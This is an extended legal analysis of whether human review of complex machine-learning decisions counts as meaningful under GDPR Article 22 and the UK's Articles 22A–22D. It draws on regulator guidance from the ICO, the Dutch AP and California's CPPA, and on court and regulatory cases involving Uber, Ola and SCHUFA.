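# Can Human Review of Complex Machine-Learning Systems Be Meaningful Enough That Their Decisions Are Not "Solely Automated"?

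## The rule on solely automated decisions and the origin of the question

In European and UK data protection law, a solely automated decision is one made about a person without meaningful human involvement. Special conditions apply when such a decision has serious consequences for the person. Suppose a lender's machine-learning model recommends refusing a loan application. An employee reads the recommendation, cannot tell why the model produced it, and approves the refusal. The applicant receives a letter with the employee's name at the bottom. Whether the decision was solely automated depends on whether the employee's review counts as meaningful involvement.

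If the employee made the decision, only the general rules on personal data apply. If the employee merely signed it, the lender also needs one of a few legal grounds for deciding this way, and the applicant can usually demand that a human look at the case again. A lender can therefore gain a good deal by placing a person at the end of the process. An argument that grew out of an exchange in 2019 holds that nobody can meaningfully review the output of a complex model, so the decision remains solely automated even if a person signs it.

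### Article 22 and its three conditions

The rule is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally titled *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Its first paragraph protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" if those decisions have legal effects on them or affect them "similarly significantly". Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person, such as whether a loan applicant will repay.

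The article allows an organisation to take such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on contract or consent, the person must at least be able to demand human intervention, give their side and challenge the decision. These decisions may not use sensitive data, such as health data, unless the person has explicitly consented or a substantial public interest justifies the use, and both cases require safeguards.

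The human intervention in that list of safeguards comes after the decision and does not change how the law classifies it. According to *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems*, from the UK data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the safeguard requires a human to step in case by case, whereas meaningful human involvement in every decision is needed for a system not to count as "solely automated".

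Article 22 applies only if three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) confirmed this in its first judgment on the article, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA.

The concept of a decision is broad. In *Minding the machine*, an early analysis of the provision that preceded Article 22, Bygrave (2000) reasoned that deciding about someone means taking a stance towards them that has some binding force on whoever takes it. On this view, an organisation could not escape the rule by calling the result a plan or advice. The CJEU later took a similar view, holding that the concept has "broad scope" and can include a number of different acts, according to the barristers' summary in Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on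 Article 22 GDPR*. A credit score can itself be the decision if the lender who receives it draws strongly on it.

The word "solely" is harder to interpret. Bygrave proposed a relative reading, in which a decision is solely automated when a person "fails to actively exercise any real influence" on the outcome, even if the organisation formally ascribes the decision to that person. Under the strict reading, which Bygrave rejected, the rule would never apply, because people write the software and so no decision is wholly the work of a machine. The EU's data protection authorities took much the same view as Bygrave in their 2017 guidelines. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, they required human involvement to be meaningful and "not a token review". A token review is a sign-off without real influence on the result.

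The condition on effects is the easiest to apply to the lender. A legal effect changes someone's rights or duties. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of similarly significant effects, one of which is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Verfassungsblog (2023) noted that nobody in the SCHUFA case disputed that granting or refusing credit is the type of decision Article 22 covers.

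The article applies only if all of its conditions are met. A bank that scores former customers for a research project, and does nothing with the scores, has taken no decision about them. A loan officer who interviews the applicant, compares the model's score with the payslips and reaches her own view has taken a decision that is not solely automated. An online shop may let a model rearrange its product pages without human review, but the effect on customers is usually too minor to count. The refused loan is clearly a decision with a significant effect, so whether the article applies depends on whether the employee's approval was more than a formality.

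The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, reads Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person objects. The lender must therefore know whether its reviewers are really reviewing before it sends its first refusal. *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, 2022) points out that if the article were only a right to invoke, an organisation could carry on until someone complained.

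### From France in 1978 to the GDPR

The rule is much older than the models that now make it difficult to apply. In *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, Djeffal (2020) traces it to a French scandal over SAFARI, a government plan to combine the state's data on each citizen under a single identifier. The government's 1976 bill would have stopped courts and public administrations from judging human behaviour based solely on automated processing. Parliament then extended the rule to private decisions.

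The final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), became law in January 1978 and treated courts more strictly than everyone else. A court assessing someone's conduct could not base its decision on an automated profile at all. A public body or a company could use such a profile, provided that it was not the sole basis for the decision. The word "sole" leaves room to argue about how carefully a person looked at the profile, a dispute that the flat ban for courts mostly avoids. The law also gave people the right to know and to contest the reasoning behind automated results used against them.

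French legislators had few actual systems in mind. They had read about "crime coefficients" in the United States and feared that decisions would no longer be humane, though they conceded that human decisions could be wrong too. Djeffal also quotes their worry about a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer".

Responsibility came up again when the European Commission drafted a Europe-wide rule. In 1990 the Commission explained that people lose their influence over institutions that judge them only by their "data shadow", the picture of them in records. Two years later it added a different concern, that a human decision-maker may give too much weight to computer output because of its "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and so abdicate responsibility. The drafters thus had in mind someone very like the lender's employee, who is present but defers to the computer.

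The result was Article 15 of Directive 95/46, adopted in 1995, which obliged every member state to grant a right against solely automated decisions. The right covered only processing meant to evaluate aspects of a person, such as creditworthiness or performance at work. The directive also entitled people to know the logic behind such decisions. Bygrave inferred that if an organisation has to explain the logic to the people concerned, its own decision-makers "must be able to comprehend the logic" as well. At minimum, he wanted them to have documentation of which categories of data the system uses and what role each one plays. A lender with a complicated model might have that documentation and still not know why the model rejected a particular applicant.

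The GDPR, which replaced the directive, added explicit consent as an exception and dropped the requirement that the processing evaluate the person. A larger change, which the European Parliament voted for in 2014, failed. It would have prevented profiling with significant effects from being based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, and required human assessment to come with an explanation of the decision. Under that wording the refused loan would be an easy case, because the refusal rested predominantly on the model whatever the employee did with the file. The negotiators dropped "predominantly", so the threshold stayed where Bygrave had put it, at real human influence. The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU and replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026.

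### Rule-based systems, learned models and opacity

The software people had in mind in the 1970s and 1980s was mostly rule-based systems, which apply rules written by people. A lender's rule might be to refuse anyone who has missed two payments in the past year. An employee can read that rule, look at the payment history and notice that one of the "missed" payments was a bank error. Such systems are still common. Bygrave, in *Machine Learning, Cognitive Sovereignty and Data Protection Rights*, observes that much of government automation, including the calculation of welfare benefits, encodes fixed legal requirements, so there is nothing for a machine to learn.

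In a learned model, a training procedure rather than a person sets the link between input and output. The lender supplies thousands of past loans and their outcomes, and the procedure adjusts the model until its predictions fit them. Developers then refine the model on a second set of data. Its output is an uncertain prediction based on statistical correlations. The combination of features that pushed an application towards refusal may not match any reason a loan officer would give.

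A model is opaque to a person who cannot tell why it produced a given output. Opacity comes in degrees. A patient person can follow a small decision tree, which is a branching series of questions, but even the experts who built a deep neural network may be unable to understand it. Some opacity results from companies keeping their models secret rather than from the mathematics. Bygrave warns against painting "boxes blacker than they really are", and adds that obscure decision-making existed long before machine learning, for example in American credit scoring before the 1970s.

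Article 22 does not use the word "opacity". As the ICO's guidance acknowledges, a few simple if-then rules can produce a solely automated decision if no human looks at the result. A model also does not fall under the article merely because it is hard to understand. Opacity matters to the classification because it affects the reviewer. The ICO is concerned that a model that is highly accurate overall will still get some individuals wrong, and that a reviewer may find those errors hard to identify, understand or fix.

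### The exchange of April 2019

The question took its present form when the ICO was working out how to audit AI systems. In April 2019, Reuben Binns, its research fellow in AI, and Valeria Gallo, a technology policy adviser, wrote a blog post to help organisations avoid having their decisions classified as solely automated "by mistake". European and UK guidance already called for active reviewers with the authority and competence to go against a recommendation. In *Automated Decision Making*, Binns and Gallo accepted that this applies to any system, however basic, and added that two further factors, automation bias and lack of interpretability, could cause a complex system's decisions to count as solely automated.

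Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny. The reviewer could assess the recommendation but stops doing so because a computer's figures look objective. When a model is not interpretable, the reviewer may be willing to assess its recommendation but lack the information to do so, and after a while may start to agree with it anyway. Both problems lead to token review but need different remedies. Training and reminders that the system is sometimes wrong may help a complacent reviewer, though they do less for an alert one who cannot see what the model has done.

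The ICO kept both factors in its later guidance, but said that interpretability poses a risk if outputs are hard to interpret and other explanation tools are "not available or reliable". A legal summary of the 2019 post, published on Mondaq, stated that the intrinsic difficulty of interpreting a recommendation would "trump any human effort" to review it meaningfully. Under the ICO's wording, an organisation can manage the risk through explanations of individual outputs, confidence scores, training and monitoring of how often reviewers agree. The summary's wording implies that no such measures could make the review meaningful.

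Data Protection Report, a law firm's blog, called the guidance in the ICO post useful but argued that interpretability would remain a problem for "true machine learning-based systems", in which the correlations between input and output are harder to identify. It suggested that many of these systems may be unable to ensure the kind of human involvement the ICO had in mind, and would then count as solely automated. Whether the strict conditions of Article 22 applied to them would depend on the nature of the decisions.

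This is a law firm's opinion, given in a few sentences at the end of a client update, and no court or regulator had ruled this way. The comment doesn't refer to a specific system and includes no evidence about how reviewers behave. It is also hedged with "may" and "many", so it is weaker than the claim that nobody can ever review a complex model. Still, the legal point is serious. If decisions by complex learned models always count as "solely" automated, the lender can't avoid Article 22 by hiring reviewers and can do so only by showing that the decision does not affect people significantly.

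However, the argument that reviewers have no real influence if they cannot identify the correlations assumes that influencing a decision requires insight into the model. One of the ICO's examples, which the blog itself summarizes, is a recruiter who interviews a candidate face to face and weighs the impression from the interview alongside the system's recommendation. That recruiter might reject the recommendation without knowing how the system arrived at it.

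Regulators remain concerned about this. The EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, warned that just including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes. It said the cause is often poor implementation or a lack of control over the system. An organisation can at least try to correct these faults.

The refused loan raises two questions, which apply equally to a job applicant or benefit claimant whose file reaches a reviewer with a model's recommendation attached. The first is whether someone who does not know why a model produced its output can review it well enough to have real influence on the decision. The second is whether the decision affects the person significantly. Article 22 applies only if no human had real influence on the decision and its effect was legal or similarly significant.

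## What the law requires of a human reviewer

It is hard to tell from outside whether a reviewer really influenced a decision, because one who agrees with a model after careful thought leaves the same signature as one who agrees without opening the file. Legislators and regulators have therefore described meaningful human involvement through things an organisation can arrange and record, such as who the reviewer is, what they look at and what they may change. Broadly, this means active review before a decision takes effect, by someone able and authorised to change it. EU texts often call it "meaningful human intervention". The texts differ on how much the reviewer must understand about the model, and the argument about opaque models depends largely on that difference.

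### The European guidelines of 2017

The common starting point is WP251, the guidelines in which the EU's data protection authorities rejected token human review. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), from the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), quotes the central passages. An organisation must ensure that oversight is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and it "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

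Authority is fairly easy to check. The lender's employee lacks it if the screen offers only an "approve" button, or if a manager reverses every decision that departs from the score.

The requirement to consider all relevant data concerns the applicant more than the model. The AP takes it to cover information that the model never processed, including anything the person adds. It warns that a decision could still count as solely automated if reviewers have no room to judge what else is relevant. In its examples, a fraud model flags an exceptionally high amount caused by a misplaced comma, or produces a wrong result from an address field left empty because the person's address is protected. A reviewer can catch both errors without knowing how the model works.

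Competence is the ambiguous part, because it could mean competence in lending or in interpreting the model. An experienced loan officer knows lending well but may not know how to interpret the model at all. Later guidance has had to fill this gap, but not all of it is meant as a legal test. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (2026), for example, is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, and the EDPS says the tool is not designed for formal compliance assessment.

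### Article 22A and the profiling clause

The UK GDPR now treats a decision as solely automated if no human had a meaningful part in it. This test is in *Automated individual decision-making*, the part of the regulation that contains Articles 22A to 22D. Parliament did not define "meaningful", but under Article 22A(2) anyone considering whether a human's part was meaningful must consider, among other factors, how far the decision rests on profiling.

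The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a chapter of draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), gives the reason for this clause. Profiling is often complex, so reviewers may find it difficult to "fully explain or challenge the outcome". The ICO therefore tells organisations to critically assess any profiling they use, especially if it involves children's information.

Binns and Gallo raised the same worry in 2019, but it has a limited role in the statute. Article 22A(2) requires consideration, among other things, of the extent to which a decision is reached by profiling. Heavy use of a complex profile therefore doesn't settle the classification by itself, but the more a decision rests on the profile, the more the rest of the review has to contribute. For the refused loan, the lender has to count the model's share in the decision against itself, and can count in its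 favour that the employee read the payslips and telephoned the applicant.

Profiling is also an imperfect proxy for complexity. A points-based credit score is profiling because it evaluates a person, even if a clerk could add it up on paper. A neural network that only reads the handwriting on a claim form evaluates nobody, so the statutory wording doesn't cover it, although it is far more complex and a reviewer would have more trouble explaining it. The clause therefore only partly supports the view that complexity decides the matter.

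Article 22D(1) allows the Secretary of State, subject to Parliament's approval, to make regulations declaring that there is or is not meaningful human involvement in the cases they describe. The regulations could declare, for example, that review of certain opaque models never counts as meaningful, or that a particular review procedure always does.

### The ICO's five criteria

The ICO gives a non-exhaustive list of five criteria for meaningful involvement. The reviewer should apply them to every decision they make about a person.

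The human should assess and review the decision at an appropriate point, so that the review has an actual impact on the outcome. "Actual impact" makes more sense if it means that the outcome depends on the review, so that a different finding would have led to a different decision. If the reviewer had to change the outcome, every decision that confirmed the model's recommendation would be solely automated, however thorough the review.

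The next elements are the ability to influence the outcome and the discretion and authority to alter the decision. A reviewer can have one without the other. The AP describes a manager who receives an automated alert about an underperforming employee and sees at once that the system has linked it to the wrong person, but nobody has ever told the manager how to make changes in the system. This manager may have authority but can't use it in practice. Conversely, a lender's employee may know how to reverse a refusal in the system, while written instructions forbid it whenever the score falls below a set figure.

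A reviewer could meet all three of these criteria without any understanding of how the model produced its score, provided they form their own view of the application and can act on it.

The fourth criterion is that the reviewer should be "suitably trained and qualified to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations, and risks". According to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*, the draft puts more weight than earlier guidance on the reviewer's capacity. The lender can meet much of this criterion even if the model is opaque, by teaching its staff what the score predicts, how often it has been wrong in tests and which kinds of applicant were rare in the training data.

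"Logic" is harder to interpret, because it could mean either the general workings of the system, such as what data it uses and which inputs usually matter most, or the reason for each particular output. The ICO doesn't say which it means, but it refers to training and qualifications, which a reviewer acquires before seeing any particular case. That fits the first reading better. Under the second, even the developers of a deep neural network might be unqualified to review it, and the criterion would become an automatic bar, which Article 22A(2) stops short of imposing.

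Finally, the reviewer should take into account the relevant data and factors "on which the decision was based". Reading the applicant's file is enough to take account of the data. But if "factors" means whatever moved the model towards refusal, the reviewer also needs a local explanation, which identifies the inputs that drove that one output. The European wording, "all the relevant data", seems to refer to the applicant's circumstances and does not require such an explanation. The difference may be an accident of drafting, but a challenger could use it to argue that the employee weighed everything in the file without knowing which parts had counted against the applicant.

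### Timing, spot checks and the people who build the system

Human involvement has to come before the organisation applies the decision to the person, while a human can still change it. The ICO gives the example of a bank whose system raises or withholds credit limits in real time, and where a human looks at a case only if the customer challenges the result. That decision lacks meaningful human involvement, and the later review is only a safeguard.

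Ad hoc spot checks are not sufficient either, because the law classifies each decision separately and some decisions will receive no check. A lender that carefully reviews one refusal in ten does not change how the law classifies the other nine. Sampling may still help the lender find faults in its model.

The people who designed or built the system don't count as human reviewers, because they did their work before any decision about a particular person and so could not have altered a specific outcome. An organisation using an opaque model therefore can't rely on the fact that human experts chose the data, set the threshold and tested the results. Someone who only types in the data for the system to process doesn't count either.

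A narrow exception covers rules that people set and that involve no evaluation of personal information. For example, if a business decides in advance which payment cards it accepts, and software then applies that choice, the ICO says that the human made the decision. A learned credit model does evaluate personal information, so its owner cannot use the exception.

The ICO also wants organisations to keep a record of how the human was involved. Its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) gives "inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement" as one reason for updating the guidance.

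All of this is still a draft. The ICO (2026) consulted on it from 31 March to 29 May, although an earlier ICO plan had promised the final version for spring. It was still not final in August, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), and on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) explains that the previous guidance stays available until the new version is complete. The new version will inform a statutory code of practice. Arnold & Porter expect that courts will have to take the code into account in relevant proceedings, which would give it more weight than guidance. Lenders can plan around the five criteria for now, but the wording on "logic" and "factors" could still change.

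### The Dutch guidance on learned models

In its March 2025 consultation draft, the AP says that organisations can generally arrange meaningful intervention well for rule-based systems. It says this is harder for learned models, because their complexity affects how far anyone can explain the results.

The AP qualifies that contrast in a footnote. "This is not to say that meaningful human intervention will never be possible" with such systems, it writes, because techniques under development may provide sufficient insight. (It calls the systems "case-based algorithms", but the context is machine learning.) The AP's reliance on better explanation methods suggests that it regards some insight into the model as necessary.

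Elsewhere in the draft, the AP acknowledges a second way to review a decision, which is to redo the whole assessment without insight into the model. It says a reviewer should have at least "a general understanding of how an algorithm arrives at its results", and that one who lacks it would "essentially have to re-evaluate the entire process" when weighing the outcome. The AP presents this as a drawback, and for a lender it is one, because fully reassessing each application uses up the time the model was supposed to save. The AP's questions for organisations include whether reviewers would be able to make the decision without the algorithm.

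According to the training topics in the draft, general understanding means that reviewers should know which inputs matter most, how the output changes when certain variables change, which groups the system may flag more often and how often it makes mistakes. Developers can answer most of these questions by testing a model on many cases, even if they cannot say why it rejected one applicant. Recognising when a particular output is likely to be wrong is harder, as is justifying a decision to accept or reject it, although a reviewer might take that justification from the applicant's file.

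The AP also accepts that one person may be unable to master both the subject and the technology. It suggests a "team-in-the-loop", in which the people who decide about applicants work with colleagues who know how to evaluate the algorithm. A doctor without statistical training, for example, should be able to consult a statistician.

In its most direct passage on opaque output, the AP says that intervention is less meaningful if the human only checks the output, especially when it is unclear how the algorithm reached it, because the decision has in essence already been made. Even then, a thorough human analysis before the final decision "can still be meaningful". Opacity therefore does not always rule out meaningful review, but the analysis must be thorough. The employee who glanced at the score and approved the refusal would not meet that standard.

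The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens published the final version on 23 July 2025. Its announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), confirmed that meaningful intervention takes a decision outside Article 22. The regulator kept the draft's four headings of people, technology and design, process, and governance, but did not settle what counts as a "decision" or when one affects somebody substantially. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the final version also requires reviewers to have adequate "AI literacy". The March draft called for training and an understanding of the algorithm but did not use that term. Several respondents to the regulator's *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) had asked for AI literacy, while others had argued that meaningful intervention is impossible where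 nobody can explain a learned system.

The AP has since taken a stricter position on the related duty to explain decisions. Its draft on the right to explanation classes large neural networks among the opaque models that cannot currently be explained adequately, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance on right to explanation*. The explanation is meant for the affected person, who needs it to check the data and challenge a solely automated decision, as Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* describes. A reviewer, by contrast, has the file, can ask for more information and can start again. The lender could therefore have an employee capable of a real review even if it could not explain its model to the applicant.

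### California's definition

California's rules on automated decision-making technology contain a similar test. The state's privacy agency, the CPPA, adopted the rules in July 2025, and businesses must comply with them from 1 January 2027, according to Sourcepoint's *California CPPA Adopts Final ADMT Regulations as Netherlands Issues Human Intervention Guidance* (2025). The rules apply if a business makes a significant decision with technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. Substantial replacement means using the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement, which the regulations define.

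According to the law firm Kegler Brown, California's definition of human involvement has three parts. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, must weigh it alongside any other relevant information, and must have the power to take the decision or alter it in light of what they find. If any of these is missing, the law treats the decision as made without human involvement. This test is more predictable for businesses than the guidance from the ICO, whose criteria are non-exhaustive, or the AP, which says its document is not a checklist.

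The three-part definition also requires the least understanding of the model. The reviewer must know how to interpret an output, which takes less than understanding the system's logic. A loan officer who knows that a score of 0.7 means about seven in ten similar borrowers repaid, and knows what the score leaves out, can arguably interpret it without knowing how the model combined its inputs. The definition has no equivalent of the UK duty to consider profiling.

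A tool is not exempt from California's rules just because it is simple. In *FSOR Appendix B*, the CPPA declined a request to put AI back into the definition of automated decisionmaking technology, because the rules cover any technology that uses personal information and computation to replace human decisions. Littler's *California's Long-Awaited Final Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking* notes that even a tool that screens out job applicants who lack a certificate may qualify. Adequate human involvement, however, can take a sophisticated learning system outside the rules.

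### Three hard cases

In one ICO example, which looks too easy, an automated clocking-in system flags that an employee has been late a certain number of times, and an HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO treats this as a decision with meaningful human involvement.

The manager needs almost no training to understand a system that counts late arrivals. Whether the decision is solely automated depends on the manager's review, which the ICO describes in half a sentence. In a similar example from the AP, an algorithm marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and the reviewer adds information the system lacked by noticing that the worker had a dentist's appointment. If a manager simply issued a warning for every flag, the review would be a token one, even though the system is perfectly transparent.

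Suppose the employer replaces the counter with a learned model that predicts how reliable each employee will be. The manager can still check the attendance records and ask the employee for an explanation, but cannot tell why the prediction was poor. Under Article 22A(2), the profiling now counts against the employer. The employer still has a good case that a human took the decision if the manager bases the warning on the recorded absences and the employee's answer. But the manager has little to review if the warning is based only on the prediction.

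Human review is less likely to count as meaningful when the reviewer has only seconds per case. The AP cites research on content moderators at a large social network, who had a few seconds for each item an algorithm had flagged. The researcher found it hard to call them decision-makers. Neither the AP nor the ICO sets a minimum review time, and the AP says no single time is ideal because the time needed depends on the context.

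A loan reviewer who clears 600 files in a seven-hour day has 42 seconds for each. That is not enough time to read three months of bank statements, so the reviewer cannot have considered all the relevant data, whatever their authority or training. On the AP's reasoning, a reviewer without insight into the model has to reassess the whole case, and therefore needs more time than a colleague who can see which rule the system applied. An organisation that combines an opaque model with a quota of several hundred files a day has probably ruled out meaningful human involvement.

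The hardest of these cases is the reviewer who may overrule the model but never has. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into categories, and advisers had formal authority to change the result. Heavy workloads, poor training and organisational pressure often prevented them from using this authority effectively, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. The AP adds that, according to the staff handbook, the system recorded every change. One adviser recalled a trainer warning that the ministry would check and that employees would "have to explain themselves". Advisers seldom went against the algorithm, and despite their formal authority they largely lacked the discretion the ICO asks for.

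A record without overrides does not by itself prove that the review was inadequate. Suppose a model is wrong in 2% of cases. A reviewer who has handled 30 files has about a 55% chance of having met no errors, so perfect agreement is very weak evidence. After 1,000 files, the reviewer should have met about 20 errors, and if they have never overridden the model, they missed or ignored nearly all of them. Even then, the fault may lie in the files, if they contained nothing that would have revealed the errors.

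The AP therefore treats the override rate as a starting point for investigation. An organisation can ask reviewers to decide some cases before they see the model's output, then compare their decisions with that output. It can also add deliberately misleading outputs to the queue and check whether reviewers reject them. Reviewers' responses to these planted errors are better evidence than the override rate, because the organisation knows in advance that they should disagree.

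## How courts and authorities have classified real systems

In the rulings described here, courts and regulators looked at what people had done with a system's output and at how much of this the organisation could prove. They never classified a system as solely automated because its model was opaque, and some of the systems they found to be solely automated were plain sets of rules that any reviewer could have read.

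### Uber and Ola drivers in Amsterdam

In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court decided three cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The drivers wanted to know how the companies' software treated them. The GDPR gives people a right to information about the logic behind a solely automated decision.

One group had lost their Uber accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said its software only raised a signal, which a specialised team then investigated using internal protocols and its own experience. Two team members had to agree before Uber closed an account. The court found that this was "meaningful human intervention" and rejected the claim, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

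The court had not examined how the team worked. Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) explain in *The Ola & Uber judgments* that the drivers did not contest Uber's description, and Dutch civil procedure treats an uncontested statement as proven. Gellert and colleagues still thought the case was clear-cut, because a whole team had made the decisions.

The court ruled against Ola on one system, which automatically imposed financial penalties on drivers for rides it marked as invalid. It classified these penalties as solely automated decisions with a significant effect. The drivers' complaints about Ola's earnings profiles, irregularity detection and trip assignment failed because the drivers had not shown that these systems affected them enough.

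In separate proceedings in April 2021, the Amsterdam court ordered Uber to reinstate several drivers within a week. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021), the court held that their dismissals could be regarded as solely automated. The decision was short, so it gives little guidance on how much a reviewer would have had to do.

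The Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave a fuller answer on 4 April 2023, when it reconsidered Uber's closure of accounts for fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber said that software called ERAF looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of the risk team then took the final decision. Uber's protocols required them to analyse other facts and circumstances as well as the software's findings.

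The lower court had accepted much the same account, but the appeal court wanted evidence. For three of the four drivers, Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the outcome, and the court saw no sign that anyone had contacted the drivers or asked for their side. It classified those three decisions as solely automated. In the fourth case, Uber said it had interviewed the driver before closing the account, and this was not disputed. The court found it sufficiently plausible that a human had really intervened.

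The court thought Uber had not shown that the work of its Kraków-based risk team was much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a temporarily blocked driver and used that conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* also reports that the court rejected the "human in the loop" defence on the facts.

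As described, ERAF was a rule-based system. The risk team could presumably have found out which rule a driver had triggered, yet the court still classified three of the decisions as solely automated. It treated the fourth differently because the driver had been interviewed, although nothing suggests that the interviewer had any special insight into the software. A lender defending the refused loan would therefore do better with notes of a conversation with the applicant than with a two-signature protocol. The fourth driver's case is still a weak precedent, since the court relied on an undisputed statement that an interview took place, not proof that it could have changed the result.

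The appeal court also ruled that day on how Uber and Ola matched drivers with passengers, set fares in advance and calculated fraud probability scores. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) reports that the court treated several of these processes as automated decisions. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a case note on the judgments, criticises the court for limiting the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. Under that limit, a person has no such right if a human takes the final decision, even if an algorithm gave that human crucial help. People in the refused applicant's position therefore have a strong reason to argue that the human had no real part in the decision.

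### The 2026 fine on Uber

The AP fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers they flagged for suspected fraud. They also deactivated drivers with low customer ratings, permanently if the ratings stayed low. The fine covers both the automated decisions and a failure to inform drivers properly.

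The AP classified the deactivations as solely automated because of the "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process", as the French regulator CNIL put it in *Automated decisions* (2026). The AP also considered the effect significant because a driver whose account is blocked can't earn anything through the platform. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna record that the district court had considered temporary blocks less serious in 2021 because their effect did not seem lasting enough.

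Uber disputes the facts, strongly disagrees with the decision and calls the fine disproportionate, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and became permanent only after human review. It also denies ever automating permanent deactivations, including those for low ratings. Uber says few drivers were affected, with 126 deactivated in Europe over low ratings in 2021. The company has appealed, and no court has given a final decision. The AP says the infringements have stopped.

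The finding does not test the claim about opaque models. If nobody looked at a case, it made no difference how well anyone understood the software, and the AP would have reached the same result whether the software applied a cut-off to average ratings or ran a deep neural network. The appeal could come closer to testing the claim, because if Uber proves that its staff looked at permanent deactivations, the judges will have to decide whether those reviews had any substance, as the Court of Appeal did in 2023.

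A foundation bringing a collective claim against the company takes the same position as the AP. In Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, it argues that Uber's software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without human intervention. No court has yet ruled on that argument.

### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

In the Uber cases, one company ran the software and employed the reviewers, whereas in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), one company calculated a score and another used it.

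SCHUFA estimates how likely a consumer is to repay a loan by assigning them to a group with similar characteristics and assuming they will behave as the group has. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in the judgment as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the elements of the calculation and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

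The data protection commissioner for the German state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ went to court in Wiesbaden. The court asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be a solely automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it.

The CJEU took the three conditions of Article 22 in turn. Its broad reading of "decision" covered the result of a credit calculation.

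In its SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU addressed in one paragraph whether the decision was based solely on automated processing. All sides agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the court treated the condition as met for that reason. It did not consider in that paragraph what the bank's employees had done. If the score is the decision, nothing they do afterwards affects whether it was solely automated, because the software produces the score before they see it.

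The CJEU considered the bank's behaviour under Article 22's condition on effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led a bank to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases", and the CJEU reasoned that such a score affects the applicant significantly. Calculating a score is therefore itself a decision under Article 22 where the score plays a "determining role" in the granting of credit.

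The CJEU then checked this reading against the purpose of the article. SCHUFA's position implied that the score was only preparation and that only the bank made a decision. If so, an applicant could not ask SCHUFA for the logic of an automated decision, because legally SCHUFA would not have made one. The applicant could ask the bank, but it generally wouldn't have the information. To close this gap, the CJEU held that scoring of this kind is prohibited unless one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies.

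Suppose the lender in the loan example buys its score from a credit agency, and the employee still approves the refusal without being able to tell why the score is low. After SCHUFA, there may be two decisions to classify. The lender's refusal is solely automated if the employee's review was a token one. If lenders draw strongly on the agency's score, the score is itself a solely automated decision, however carefully the employee reviews the refusal, because that review happens after the score has been calculated.

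The employee's work is still evidence of how strongly the lender relies on the score. The score isn't playing a determining role if staff regularly grant loans to people with low scores after reading their payslips, but it probably is if they refuse 980 out of 1,000 such people. The answer is less clear when careful staff assess every file independently and agree with the score nearly every time because it is accurate. The words "draws strongly" suggest reliance rather than mere agreement, but the CJEU did not explain how to tell the two apart or how high the rate of agreement must be.

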